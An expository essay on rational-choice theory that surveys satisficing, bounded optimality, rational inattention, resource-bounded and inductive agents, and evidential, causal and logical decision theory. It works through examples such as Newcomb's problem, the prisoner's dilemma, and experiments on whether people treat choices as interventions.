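A seller who satisfices by accepting the first offer of at least $280,000 does what homo economicus would do. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) note in *Satisficing* that the best solutions to search problems often have this form. For example, someone who wants the best candidate from a long random sequence, and can't go back to earlier ones, should look at the first 37% without choosing any, then take the first candidate who is better than all of them.

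But the seller could calculate the $280,000 only because she knew how likely each offer was. Simon pointed out that a real seller seldom has this information. He expected her to start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust, without calculating probabilities. Artinger and Gigerenzer found in 2016 that almost all the online used-car dealers they studied did something similar, cutting the price after a fixed time if a car hadn't sold. Two nearly identical cars at the same dealer could therefore have different prices if one had been there longer.

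Satisficing also differs from maximising when all the options are available at once. If the seller has offers of $281,000 and $295,000 on her desk and reads the lower one first, a strict satisficer accepts it. Someone choosing a job can set separate levels for salary, climate and prestige, and take the first job that meets all of them. She doesn't have to decide how much salary a better climate is worth, so her preferences don't have to be complete. Simon's theory therefore needs neither a single scale nor maximisation, but its predictions are less definite because they depend on where the aspiration levels start, how they change and the order in which the agent finds its options.

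### Counting the cost of thought

Economists who want to keep maximisation can treat thinking as one more thing that has a price. I. J. Good, who proved the theorem about free evidence, called ordinary maximisation "type I" rationality. He defined "type II" rationality in 1971 as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". If a(d) is the act that the agent would choose after deliberation d, it should pick the d that maximises

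expected utility of a(d) − cost of d.

Suppose a woman has a favourite among several phone contracts. She thinks an hour of comparing them has a 30% chance of changing her mind, and would save her $80 if it did. Her expected saving is 0.3 × $80 = $24. If she values her time at $30 an hour, she should sign the contract she already likes.

But she had to think to arrive at the 30% and the $80. If she must also decide optimally how long to spend on those estimates, she needs further estimates, which take more thought, and so on without end. This is the *regress objection* to type II rationality.

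The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian (1995) add in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that deciding how to deliberate is often harder than the original problem. A type II chess player would examine the lines of play that lead to the best move it can find in the time allowed, but identifying those lines might take longer than examining them.

One could reply that the stakes shrink. The woman can't gain much by planning how to spend an hour worth only $24, so any crude rule will do. This seems right for phone contracts, but it assumes that she can tell when the stakes are small. If one contract has a ruinous penalty clause that she hasn't noticed, her estimate of $80 is badly wrong, and she would discover the error only by thinking more.

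She could also end the regress with a fixed rule that she doesn't justify each time, such as never spending more than an hour on a contract. Chess programs have long used rules like this to limit how far ahead they search. Simon's aspiration level works similarly, since the agent stops without estimating how much time or effort further search would take. These rules end the regress, but type II rationality no longer explains why the agent should use one rule rather than another.

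### The best program for the machine

Russell and Subramanian ask which program would do best on a given machine, rather than which act or deliberation is best. For a machine M and a range of environments E, let V(l, M, E) be the expected utility when M runs program l in E. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if its program has the highest V of all the programs M can run.

No program on an ordinary personal computer can always play the best chess move. A program that searched every line to the end would eventually find it, but would lose on time long before then. But a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected results under tournament rules. Any such program is bounded-optimal, even if many of its moves are mistakes.

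This standard doesn't lead to a regress, because the program doesn't have to justify how it spends its time. If it deliberates about how to deliberate, V already includes the effect of the delay. The designer does the optimising beforehand, but also has limited time and may settle for a program that isn't the best. Unlike perfect rationality, the standard can still be met, because some program always meets it.

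Russell and Subramanian show how to build bounded-optimal agents for a simple class of machines and tasks. Their example is a machine that reads postcodes and must send each letter to a bin before the next one arrives. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten seconds. The machine has a quick procedure that takes two seconds and is right 40% of the time, and a slow one that takes six seconds and is right 90% of the time. It uses the best answer it has when the next letter arrives.

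| Program | Chance of sorting the letter correctly |
|---|---|
| Quick only | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 |
| Slow only | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 |
| Quick, then slow | 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42 |

If the deadline were known to be exactly seven seconds, the machine should run only the slow procedure. Russell and Subramanian prove that with a known deadline, the best program is the single most accurate procedure that finishes in time. With an uncertain deadline, the best program may be a sequence of procedures in order of increasing accuracy. They give algorithms for finding the best sequence, and for some common patterns of deadlines, the computation this takes grows only with the square of the number of available procedures. In a simulation with 40 neural networks of different speeds, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network when letters arrived every ten seconds on average.

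They also describe a program for a designer who doesn't know the pattern of deadlines. It runs the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, then four, eight and so on. On a machine four times as fast, this program always has an answer at least as good as any program on the original machine could have by then. After t seconds, the faster machine has done what would take the original 4t seconds, which is enough to finish all the shorter programs and one designed for a deadline of t or longer.

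Bounded optimality keeps the maximisation of expected utility but applies it to programs. The agent need not contain utilities or probabilities, and its choices need not obey the axioms. This fits Camara's finding that a greedy rule which breaks the axioms can do much better than any tractable agent which obeys them. The main weakness of bounded optimality is practical, since Russell and Subramanian built only very simple agents and expected the strict form to be difficult to achieve for more complex ones.

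### Paying for attention

Another approach lets the agent choose how closely to look at the world. In the theory of *rational inattention*, which the economist Christopher Sims introduced in 2003, the agent pays for information according to how much it reduces uncertainty. Sims measured uncertainty by *entropy*, which for possibilities with probabilities p₁ to pₙ is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ).

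Entropy is one bit for a fair coin and zero for an agent that is certain. If I is the amount by which the agent expects its entropy to fall, and each bit costs k, the agent maximises

expected utility − k × I.

Suppose a man must choose between two insurance policies that offer the same cover. He knows that one is $100 cheaper once he includes all the fees, but he considers each equally likely to be the cheaper one. He can read the small print as closely as he likes, at a cost equivalent to $50 per bit. If he reads enough to choose correctly with probability q, he expects to save 100q dollars, and he has bought 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q) bits. His best q satisfies

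q / (1 − q) = 2^(100/50) = 4,

so q is 0.8.

| Reading | Chance of choosing correctly | Expected saving | Cost of attention | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | $50 | $0 | $50.00 |
| Optimal | 80% | $80 | $13.90 | $66.10 |
| Complete | 100% | $100 | $50 | $50.00 |

He therefore chooses the wrong policy one time in five, and is right to accept that risk. If $200 were at stake, he would read more closely and be wrong only one time in 17. If he had started out at least 80% confident about which policy was cheaper, he would have read nothing.

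The theory predicts that people make more mistakes when less is at stake, whereas homo economicus never makes any. But it keeps most of the older model. The agent still knows all the possible states and their probabilities, and effortlessly works out the best way to read the small print. The formula also doesn't count the effort of calculation, since a logically omniscient agent has no uncertainty about mathematics to reduce.

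### Paying for computation

In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) model an agent that chooses an algorithm and whose utility depends on both the result and the algorithm's complexity, such as its running time. In one example, the agent gets $1,000 for correctly stating whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer and gets $1 for passing. Homo economicus always wins the $1,000. An agent whose utility falls as running time grows may prefer a quick test that is usually right, and pass if the test takes too long. To represent the agent's doubts, Halpern and colleagues drop the assumption of logical omniscience and let the agent give some probability to impossible states, such as one in which a composite number is prime.

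The agent may then pay for information that would be worthless to homo economicus. Suppose a valuable secret is in a safe with a combination of 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits reduces the number of combinations to try from about 1.1 trillion to about a million, even though those digits contain no information about the secret itself.

The effort of taking in information can also explain behaviour that looks biased. Suppose two jurors find evidence tiring to absorb, and each stops listening once one side is three items ahead. The first juror starts with a leaning towards guilt equivalent to one item, and the second starts neutral. The court presents two items of evidence for guilt, followed by five for innocence. The first juror reaches her threshold after two items and votes guilty. The second hears all seven and votes innocent. They reach opposite verdicts in the same trial,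 though each followed a sensible policy for someone who finds every item tiring.

Halpern and colleagues also review research that limits the agent's memory instead of deducting utility for using it. The agent is a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that moves between them as signals arrive. The economist Andrea Wilson studied automata that must eventually decide which of two possibilities is true. She found that the best ones ignore all but the strongest signal for each side and rarely leave the states at either end once they reach them. These automata, too, can disagree after identical evidence.

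Halpern and colleagues study a problem in which, unlike in Wilson's, the truth can change. An agent repeatedly chooses between a safe act worth 0 and a risky act worth 1 in good times and −1 in bad times. The times have a one in a thousand chance of changing each round, and the agent gets signals about them only when it takes the risk. Their automaton has a row of states and plays safe only in the lowest, which it occasionally leaves to try the risky act. In the other states, it moves up one state after the most encouraging signal, moves down one after the most discouraging, and ignores the rest. In their simulations, an automaton with five states averaged more than 0.4 per round, while an agent that always knew whether times were good would average 0.5.

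Both kinds of agent still maximise utility, as Halpern and colleagues say. But someone has to choose the algorithm or automaton, and the theory doesn't count the cost of that choice. A theorist who can choose any cost function can also make almost any behaviour look optimal. To avoid this, economists need to measure the costs separately or use the same ones to predict behaviour in new situations.

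### Cutting the decision tree short

An agent planning a series of decisions may have to stop looking ahead before it reaches the final outcomes. In *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, Peter Hammond (2026) extends his earlier defence of expected utility to this situation. Wherever the agent cuts off a branch of its decision tree, it assigns the cut point an estimate of the expected utility it would have found by analysing the rest of the branch. It then applies backward induction to the shortened tree as usual.

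In one of Hammond's examples, an agency is considering whether to deepen a village well, which might lower the water table under neighbouring villages. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that the groundwater has a 70% chance of being plentiful, in which case the project is worth 40. If it isn't plentiful, the neighbours may dig deeper wells of their own, and food prices and wages may change. The agency can't work through all these consequences, so it ends that branch of its decision tree there and assigns it a value of −60. The project's expected value is then 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 10, and the agency goes ahead. If it had assigned −100 instead, the expected value would have been −2.

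The decision therefore depends on a number that the axioms don't supply. Chess programs can estimate such numbers by playing out a position many times with some randomness in the moves and averaging the results, but an agency can't replay the history of a village.

Hammond's agent also revises its tree as it goes. After each decision, it drops the branches it can no longer reach and uses the time saved to examine the others more closely. Hammond illustrates the danger of failing to revise with Vladimir Kramnik, the world chess champion, who overlooked a checkmate in one move against the computer program Deep Fritz in 2006. Kramnik had been planning his losing move for several turns and had repeatedly rechecked his calculations. Hammond suggests that he had become fixed on an earlier model of the game. The agent may also discover possibilities that weren't in its tree, which Hammond calls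 *enlivening* the tree.

Hammond keeps more of homo economicus than Simon does, because his agent maximises expected utility exactly within its shortened decision tree. He thinks satisficing belongs in the choice of how much detail the tree includes. But this brings back the question of how long to deliberate, because the agent still has to decide where to cut the tree, and finding the optimal cut could require analysing the branches it wanted to leave out.

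### Learning which advice to trust

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, depart further from expected utility. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option, estimates the reward it will get, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the actual reward. It also considers a set of *hypotheses*, which are procedures that recommend an option and promise a reward for taking it. The agent is rational if it meets two conditions:

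1. *No overestimation.* In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
2. *Coverage.* If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by taking the options it recommends. The rewards in these tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

For example, suppose each decision is between a sure reward of x, which varies, and a bet that pays 1 if a remote binary digit of pi is 1 and 0 otherwise. We can assume the agent can't compute the digits in time or predict them better than chance.

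One hypothesis always recommends the sure reward and promises x. Following it always earns x, so the agent can't keep rejecting it, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.49. In tests, the bet earns about 0.5 on average, so the agent can't keep rejecting this hypothesis either. The same is true for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, so the agent's estimates must rise to at least 0.5. Since the agent mustn't overestimate, it has to earn the larger of x and 0.5 on average. It can do that only by almost always taking the sure reward when x is above 0.5 and the bet when x is below 0.5.

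Oesterheld and colleagues prove two general guarantees of this kind. If the agent can efficiently identify an option that gives a reward of at least some amount each time, its long-run average reward will be at least the average of those amounts. So nobody can keep extracting money from it when it could safely refuse. And if the agent lacks the computing power to predict an option's rewards but knows their average, it will earn at least that average.

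Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction among hypotheses before each decision. Each hypothesis recommends an option and bids the reward it predicts, up to its wealth. The agent takes the highest bidder's option. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so hypotheses that predict too much reward run out of money. Small allowances let them bid again and be tested further. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers.

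The guarantees apply only in the long run. An agent could choose badly for its first million decisions and still meet both conditions, so the theory doesn't help someone who chooses a pension once. The agent also considers only the reward from its current decision, not the effect on later ones. Oesterheld and colleagues contrast this with bounded optimality, which sets a standard for performance over the agent's actual life but is generally hard to achieve.

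Their agent still has a single scale of rewards and must learn to get higher ones. It doesn't need to start with probabilities for every state or with preferences that satisfy Savage's axioms, and it behaves like an expected-utility maximiser only where it has learned to.

The theory also covers some problems in which standard theory leads to a contradiction. Suppose an agent can choose between a certain 0.5 and an option that pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the 0.5 in this same problem, and nothing otherwise. A logically omniscient agent that doesn't choose at random would know what its program was going to choose. If it were going to take the 0.5, the other option would be worth 1, so it should take that instead. If it were going to take the other option, that option would be worth nothing, so it should take the 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent learns to take the 0.5 almost every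 time, because the other option pays nothing whenever the agent tries it.

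## Whether the agent takes account of what causes what

In that last problem, an option's payoff depended on what the agent was going to choose. Savage's framework excludes such problems by requiring that the agent's acts not affect the states, and its tables don't record what causes what. The agent also values outcomes regardless of what caused them.

### How an outcome came about

Suppose I get $2 of a $10 prize and a stranger gets $8. In one case the stranger chose this split, and in the other a coin toss determined it. If outcomes are amounts of money, the two cases have the same outcome, so homo economicus must value them equally, and so must Fehr and Schmidt's inequality-averse agent. If the inequality-averse agent would throw away its $2 to spite a greedy stranger, it would also throw away the $2 after the coin toss.

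Most people treat these cases differently. The management scholar Sally Blount found in 1995 that responders in the ultimatum game would accept smaller offers from a random device than from a person who stood to gain.

We could add the cause to the outcome, so that "$2 from a coin" and "$2 from someone who kept $8" have different utilities. But Savage's agent would then have to rank an act that yields "$2 because the coin landed heads" when the coin lands tails. This is the same difficulty that regret caused in Allais's choices.

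### The same data and opposite advice

Ignoring causes matters more when the agent is predicting what its acts will do. Suppose half of all people take a vitamin. In a year, 10% of those who take it fall ill, compared with 30% of those who don't. Illness costs 100 and the vitamin costs 5. A woman who knows these figures is deciding whether to take it.

If the vitamin protects people, her risk is 10% with it and 30% without it. Her expected loss is then 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 15 if she takes it and 0.3 × 100 = 30 if she doesn't.

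But perhaps the vitamin does nothing. Suppose half of all people are careful about their health, and their risk is 10% because they eat and sleep well, while everyone else's is 30%. So far, all the careful people have taken the vitamin and nobody else has. Carefulness is then a *common cause* of taking the vitamin and staying well, so the data look the same as if the vitamin worked. If the woman doesn't know which half she belongs to, her risk is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%, whether or not she takes the vitamin.

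| Explanation | Average cost of taking it | Average cost of not taking it |
|---|---|---|
| The vitamin protects | 15 | 30 |
| Carefulness explains everything | 25 | 20 |

More data of the same kind wouldn't help her choose between the explanations. An experimenter could find out which is right by tossing a coin to decide who gets the vitamin, since the result of the toss doesn't depend on how careful a person is. If the vitamin protects, 10% of those who get it and 30% of those who don't will fall ill. If it does nothing, about 20% of each group will.

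If she has to decide before anyone runs the trial, she can weigh the explanations by their probability. If q is the probability that the vitamin protects, taking it costs 25 − 10q on average and not taking it costs 20 + 10q, so she should take it if q is above a quarter. At q = 0.5, taking it costs 20 and not taking it costs 25. If she could learn the truth first, her average cost would be 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 20 = 17.5, so the trial's result is worth 20 − 17.5 = 2.5 to her.

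The same question arose about smoking when the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* recounts that tobacco companies promoted a story of this kind, hoping that people who believed it would keep smoking. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, recommend a table with one column for "smoking causes cancer" and one for "smoking doesn't cause cancer". The table shows that the decision depends on which of these is true, and a smoker's choice can't affect that.

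### Where the causes went in Savage's table

The woman can't use "falls ill" and "stays well" as her states, because the vitamin might affect whether she falls ill. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this mistake with a student who divides her table into "will pass" and "won't pass". Not studying is more fun in both columns, so she concludes that she shouldn't study, although studying would make her much more likely to pass.

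Proper states specify what would happen to the woman under each act. If we assume that the vitamin never makes anyone ill, there are three:

| State | Cost with vitamin | Cost without | Probability if it protects | Probability if it does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill either way | 105 | 100 | 10% | 20% |
| Ill only without it | 5 | 100 | 20% | 0% |
| Well either way | 5 | 0 | 70% | 80% |

These figures give the same average costs as before. The costs are the same on both explanations, so the explanations differ only in the probabilities of the states. Observation alone can't establish those probabilities, because nobody can see what would have happened to the same person if she had chosen differently. An agent using Savage's theory can therefore choose correctly only if it has already answered the causal question.

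The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dropped the requirement that states be independent of acts in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). As Schmidtz and Wright explain, Savage attached one probability to each column, whereas Jeffrey added a second table with a probability for each state given each act. Suppose the student has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't. If she studies, her utility is 1 if she passes and −8 if she fails. If she doesn't study, it is 5 if she passes and −2 if she fails. The expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6, so she studies.

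In general, Jeffrey's agent maximises

V(A) = P(S₁ | A) × u(A and S₁) + … + P(Sₙ | A) × u(A and Sₙ).

Here P(S | A) is the probability that Bayes' rule would give S if the agent learned that it was going to do A. *Evidential decision theory* is the rule of maximising V. It doesn't use the notion of cause, and the agent can divide up the states however it likes.

But maximizing V leads the woman to the same choice under both explanations. Her probability of illness is 10% conditional on taking the vitamin and 30% conditional on not taking it, whether or not the vitamin protects her, so she pays 5 for it even when she is certain it does nothing.

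### Replacing evidence with effects

*Causal decision theory* uses the probability that a state *would* come about if the agent did A, which we can write with two strokes:

U(A) = P(S₁ // A) × u(A and S₁) + … + P(Sₙ // A) × u(A and Sₙ).

The two kinds of supposition can give very different answers. If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, then somebody else did, since we know Kennedy was shot. But if Oswald *hadn't* shot him, probably nobody would have. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed the causal formula in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in 1978, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*.

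In Lewis's 1981 version, the agent lists every hypothesis K about how the things it cares about depend on its acts. It then works out the utility of each act under each hypothesis and weights the results by P(K). The woman did this when she gave probability q to the hypothesis that the vitamin protects.

A more recent version defines the causal probability by an *intervention*. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, explains that intervening on an act means cutting it off from its usual causes and forcing it to happen. The experimenter's coin toss intervenes on taking the vitamin, because it removes the influence of carefulness.

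Defenders of the evidential theory reply that a real woman would have more evidence. If carefulness leads people to take the vitamin by making them worry about their health, she can notice whether she worries. Once she knows she is careful, her risk is 10% whether or not she takes the vitamin, and if she knows she is careless, it is 30% either way. Skipping the vitamin then maximises both V and U, because it saves her the 5. Philosophers call this the *tickle defence*, after the urge to smoke that Fisher's gene would produce. It works only if the agent can detect the common cause, or something through which the cause has all its influence on her choice.

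Vassend observes that evidential theorists who argue this way are in effect copying causal reasoning, which he thinks they can't always do. Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of recovering if she does nothing and a 40% chance if she takes either of two harmful drugs. She should do nothing, because doing nothing has no effect on the illness. But if she thinks she is equally likely to choose any of the three, her overall chance of recovery is about 47%. Learning that she will do nothing raises it to 60%, so in evidential terms doing nothing promotes recovery.

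This happens because the overall probability is an average of the probabilities given each act, so an act that leaves it unchanged can't be better than all the others. The evidential agent still makes the right choice here, and its defenders may be satisfied with that. Vassend isn't, because he thinks a theory of rational action should also capture the reasons for a choice.

### Newcomb's problem

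The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known test case in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the opaque box or both boxes. Yesterday, a predictor who is right 99% of the time predicted your choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and left the box empty if she expected you to take both.

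| Act | She predicted one box | She predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If utility is proportional to money, the evidential values are

V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(both) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000,

so an evidential agent takes one box. It would do so even if the predictor were right only 50.1% of the time.

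A causal agent reasons that the million is either already in the box or not. If the agent assigns probability p to its being there, taking that box alone is worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

People who favour taking only the opaque box point out that those who do so nearly always leave with a million, while those who take both boxes nearly always leave with a thousand. Causal theorists answer that the one-boxers had better options. Business-class passengers are richer than economy passengers, but buying an expensive ticket doesn't make anyone rich. Someone who found a million in the opaque box could have had $1,001,000 by taking both.

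The comparison with air travel isn't exact, because the passengers didn't get their money from someone who had predicted which ticket they would buy. In Newcomb's problem, anyone could have joined the richer group by being the kind of person who takes one box. Causal theorists can accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise in which it is rational to become disposed to take one box, even though the act itself is still irrational.

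To see the case for taking both boxes, imagine that a friend has looked inside the opaque one and will tell you which choice would leave you richer. She will tell you to take both, whether it is empty or full. You know her advice before she gives it, so it seems you should follow it even if she doesn't exist. A one-boxer can only reply that people who follow such advice nearly always find the opaque box empty.

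Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no influence on the contents, but only the opaque box if they couldn't rule influence out. This is sensible because taking one box gains $979,000 (990,000 − 11,000) if the prediction somehow responds to the choice, and loses only $1,000 if it doesn't. A causal agent should therefore take one box if it thinks the chance of influence is above about 1 in 980. Taking one box may seem intuitively right partly because people have about this much doubt that the choice has no influence.

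### Paying not to know, and paying to be forced

Both kinds of agent do things in Newcomb's problem that look like a waste of money. Suppose, for example, that the predictor threatens to show an evidential agent what is in the opaque box unless it pays her $100,000. If the agent sees the contents, it will take both boxes, because its choice is no longer evidence of what they contain. It therefore regards looking as a sign that the opaque box is empty, and expects about $11,000 if it looks. It expects $890,000 if it pays and takes only the opaque box, so it pays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2024 proof by Nielsen that only causal decision theory respects the value of information.

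A causal agent wastes money in a different way. Before the prediction, it would pay $10 for a guard who will shoot it if it takes both boxes, because the guard's presence will cause the predictor to put in the million. After the prediction, it would pay another $10 to send the guard away. The example comes from Arbital's online essay *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*, which compares such an agent to people who pay to reverse their own choices in the Allais problem. The causal theorist replies that circumstances have changed, since the guard could influence the prediction only before the predictor made it. This repeats the earlier dispute about resolute choice, over whether to judge the policy or each act separately.

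The causal formula can also give the wrong forecast for the act the agent chooses. If carefulness explains everything, the woman calculates that refusing the vitamin will cost 20. But refusing it is evidence that she is careless, so once she has refused, she should expect a cost of 30. The error doesn't affect her choice, because taking the vitamin would have been 5 worse in any case.

In other problems it does matter. In a story that Gibbard and Harper discuss, Death has predicted whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will wait for him there. The more the man leans towards one city, the more confident he becomes that Death is there, and the better the other looks. Whichever city he settles on, he will then think the other is better.

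The philosopher Andy Egan found cases in which the causal formula gives a definite answer that many people reject. In one, Paul can press a button that kills every psychopath. He thinks there is a 1% chance that he is one, but he is sure that only a psychopath would press it. Suppose a world without psychopaths is worth 1 to him and his own death −50. Pressing the button can't turn him into a psychopath, so its causal value is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.49. By this formula he should press it, even though doing so would convince him that he is about to die.

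*Egan and Agents* defends a modified evidential theory against both Newcomb's and Egan's cases. It tests whether a correlation is misleading by holding fixed some feature that matters to the agent, is correlated with the acts and is causally independent of them. But an agent that applies this test has to know what its acts cause, and evidential theorists had hoped to avoid requiring that knowledge. Jeffrey had a similar problem when he first proposed that an agent should choose an act only if the act still looks best on the supposition that the agent has decided on it. Joyce argues in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* that valid arguments of this kind presuppose causal decision theory. Jeffrey later held that Newcomb problems aren't decisions.

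### Playing against a copy

Newcomb's problem is far-fetched, but economists teach a close relative of it. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, the police question two partners in crime separately. Each cares only about his own sentence:

| Act | Partner confesses | Partner stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Confess | 5 years | 0 years |
| Stay silent | 8 years | 1 year |

Confessing shortens a prisoner's sentence by at least a year, whatever the partner does. The standard conclusion is that rational prisoners both confess and serve five years each, though they would have served one year each if both had stayed silent.

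Suppose the partners think alike, so that each is 80% confident that the other will make the same choice he does. An evidential agent expects 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 years if he confesses and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years if he stays silent, so he stays silent. He would do the same at any confidence above two thirds. If the partners are exact copies, the choice is in effect between five years and one. A causal agent still confesses, because the other prisoner is in another room and his own choice cannot affect what the other does. Lewis, like Gibbard and Harper, noted that each prisoner then faces a Newcomb problem, with the other prisoner's choice in place of the predictor's.

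Arbital uses cases like this to challenge economists directly. It argues that several textbook conclusions depend on causal decision theory, among them that voting is hardly ever worth the trouble, that a rational responder accepts $1 out of $10, and that rational people pay blackmailers. It recommends *logical decision theory*, on which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its own decision procedure everywhere that procedure matters, including in copies of itself and in other people's predictions. The agent picks the policy π that maximises

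the sum over outcomes o of P(o, given that my procedure outputs π) × u(o).

Logical decision theory differs from evidential theory when the agent already knows the result of the prediction. Suppose a selfish driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take it to town only if he can tell that it will pay him $1,000 once it arrives. A causal agent wouldn't pay in town, because it would already be safe. An evidential agent wouldn't either, because it would already know it was safe, and paying would be no further good news. The driver foresees this and would leave either agent behind. A logical agent would pay, so he rescues it.

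Suppose the better election result is worth $1,000 to you and going to the polls costs you $5. If your vote has a one in a million chance of deciding the election, it is worth a tenth of a cent. But if you belong to a group of 50,000 people who will all reach the same decision for the same reasons, and the group has a 1% chance of deciding the election, voting is worth $10 to each member.

In the ultimatum game, a logical responder might accept $4 out of $10 only 83% of the time and $3 only 71% of the time. A proposer who tried to keep $6 would then earn $4.98 on average, and one who tried to keep $7 would earn $4.97, both slightly less than the $5 from an equal split.

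How much of this applies to people depends on how similarly they make decisions. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter invited twenty friends to play a prisoner's dilemma by post, and strongly hinted that equally clever people would reach the same answer. Each cooperator would receive $3 from every other cooperator, while each defector would receive $5 from every cooperator and $1 from every other defector. If everyone had cooperated, they would have earned $57 each. Instead, fourteen defected and earned $43 each, and the six who cooperated earned $15 each. With these payoffs, cooperating makes sense for a selfish player only if at least seven others will make the same choice he does.

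The theory is also unfinished. According to Arbital, the theory's proponents have no general method for working out what would follow if a procedure had a different output, and they have not derived a unique solution to the ultimatum game. Sufficiently clever agents can still blackmail the versions they have written down. Economists have other explanations for costly voting and rejected offers, such as a sense of duty or a dislike of unfairness. The challenge is strongest against the claim that rational players must defect even against exact copies of themselves, because that claim depends on a dispute philosophers haven't settled.

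### Reading causal beliefs from preferences

Savage inferred an agent's probabilities from its choices between bets. In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont (2024) similarly infer an agent's beliefs about causes from how it ranks interventions. They describe the world by variables. Factors outside the model fix some of these, and equations determine the rest from those factors and from one another. An intervention sets one or more of the variables determined by equations to chosen values. The agent also ranks conditional interventions, such as "if there is flu about, take the vitamin, and otherwise do nothing".

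The key step is to check whether the woman is indifferent between taking the vitamin and taking it while having someone also guarantee that she stays well. If she is indifferent, we can infer that she thinks the vitamin alone would keep her well. If she would rather have the guarantee, she doesn't think the vitamin is enough.

Halpern and Piermont's axioms make these inferences fit together:

1. *Cancellation*: roughly, if two lists of actions prescribe the same interventions the same number of times in every situation, the agent can't consistently favour one list over the other. This allows us to find probabilities and utilities.
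2. *Model uniqueness*: for each setting of the outside factors, the agent considers at most one arrangement of the other variables possible before it acts.
3. *Definiteness*: after any intervention, every other variable has some value that the agent would not pay to impose.
4. *Centeredness*: setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing else.
5. *Recursivity*: there are no causal loops.

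They prove that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a set of equations, a probability for each setting of the outside factors, and a utility function under which the agent always prefers the intervention with the higher expected utility. An economist could therefore test whether someone's choices fit any causal model at all.

The preferences don't always identify a single model. If the woman doesn't care what colour her urine is, she is indifferent to any guarantee about it, so we can't learn from her choices whether she thinks the vitamin turns it yellow. Halpern and Piermont show that the model is unique exactly when, in every situation the agent considers possible, only one value of each variable passes the indifference test.

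Utility in this theory depends on the values of all the variables, so the agent can care whether a coin or a person chose the split. But the agent can't care whether a variable got its value from the equations or from an intervention, as long as every variable ends up the same. The theory covers only a single decision. The agent has no doubts about the equations, so to represent the woman's doubt about the vitamin, we would have to add "whether the vitamin works" to the outside factors. Like Savage's theory, this theory requires preferences about things nobody can do, such as setting an illness to "absent" directly.

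### Whether people treat their choices as interventions

*The causal psycho-logic of choice* (Sloman and Hagmayer, 2006) proposes that people decide by imagining interventions in a simplified causal model. If I see a stranger taking vitamins, I can infer that he is probably careful about his health. The theory predicts that if I decide to take them myself, I won't infer the same about myself, because I think of my choice as cut off from its usual causes.

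Hagmayer and Sloman reported four experiments on this theory in *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions*. In the first two, participants chose according to the causal structure behind a scenario rather than the statistical relation between actions and outcomes. Someone who reasons this way takes the vitamin if it protects people, but refuses it if those who take it do better only because they are more careful. In the other two experiments, participants treated choices and interventions similarly.

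Other experiments are consistent with this. In Waldmann and Hagmayer's *Seeing Versus Doing*, people first learned about a causal system only by observing it. They then made different predictions depending on whether they believed that an event had simply occurred or that someone had brought it about. Hagmayer and Meder found that people making repeated decisions used their causal beliefs to work out how a change in the problem would affect them. People in these studies behaved more like causal agents than evidential ones, though most of the problems were ordinary ones in which few philosophers would defend following a bare correlation.

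Knowing about causes doesn't always improve decisions. *How causal information affects decisions* found that causal models helped people in unfamiliar situations, but that people with experience of a subject became less confident and decided less accurately when given a causal model.

People may also be wrong to treat their choices as interventions. Schwarz objects that a genuine choice need not be an intervention in the technical sense. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor succeeds because something about you yesterday influences both her prediction and your choice today. If your choice were cut off from its usual causes, she couldn't predict it so well. A causal theorist can answer that the agent should imagine an intervention only to work out what its act would cause, and needn't believe that one is taking place. Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025), in *Decision making, symmetry and structure*,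 look for assumptions that would justify identifying actions with interventions, starting from models that link actions to outcomes without further causal assumptions.

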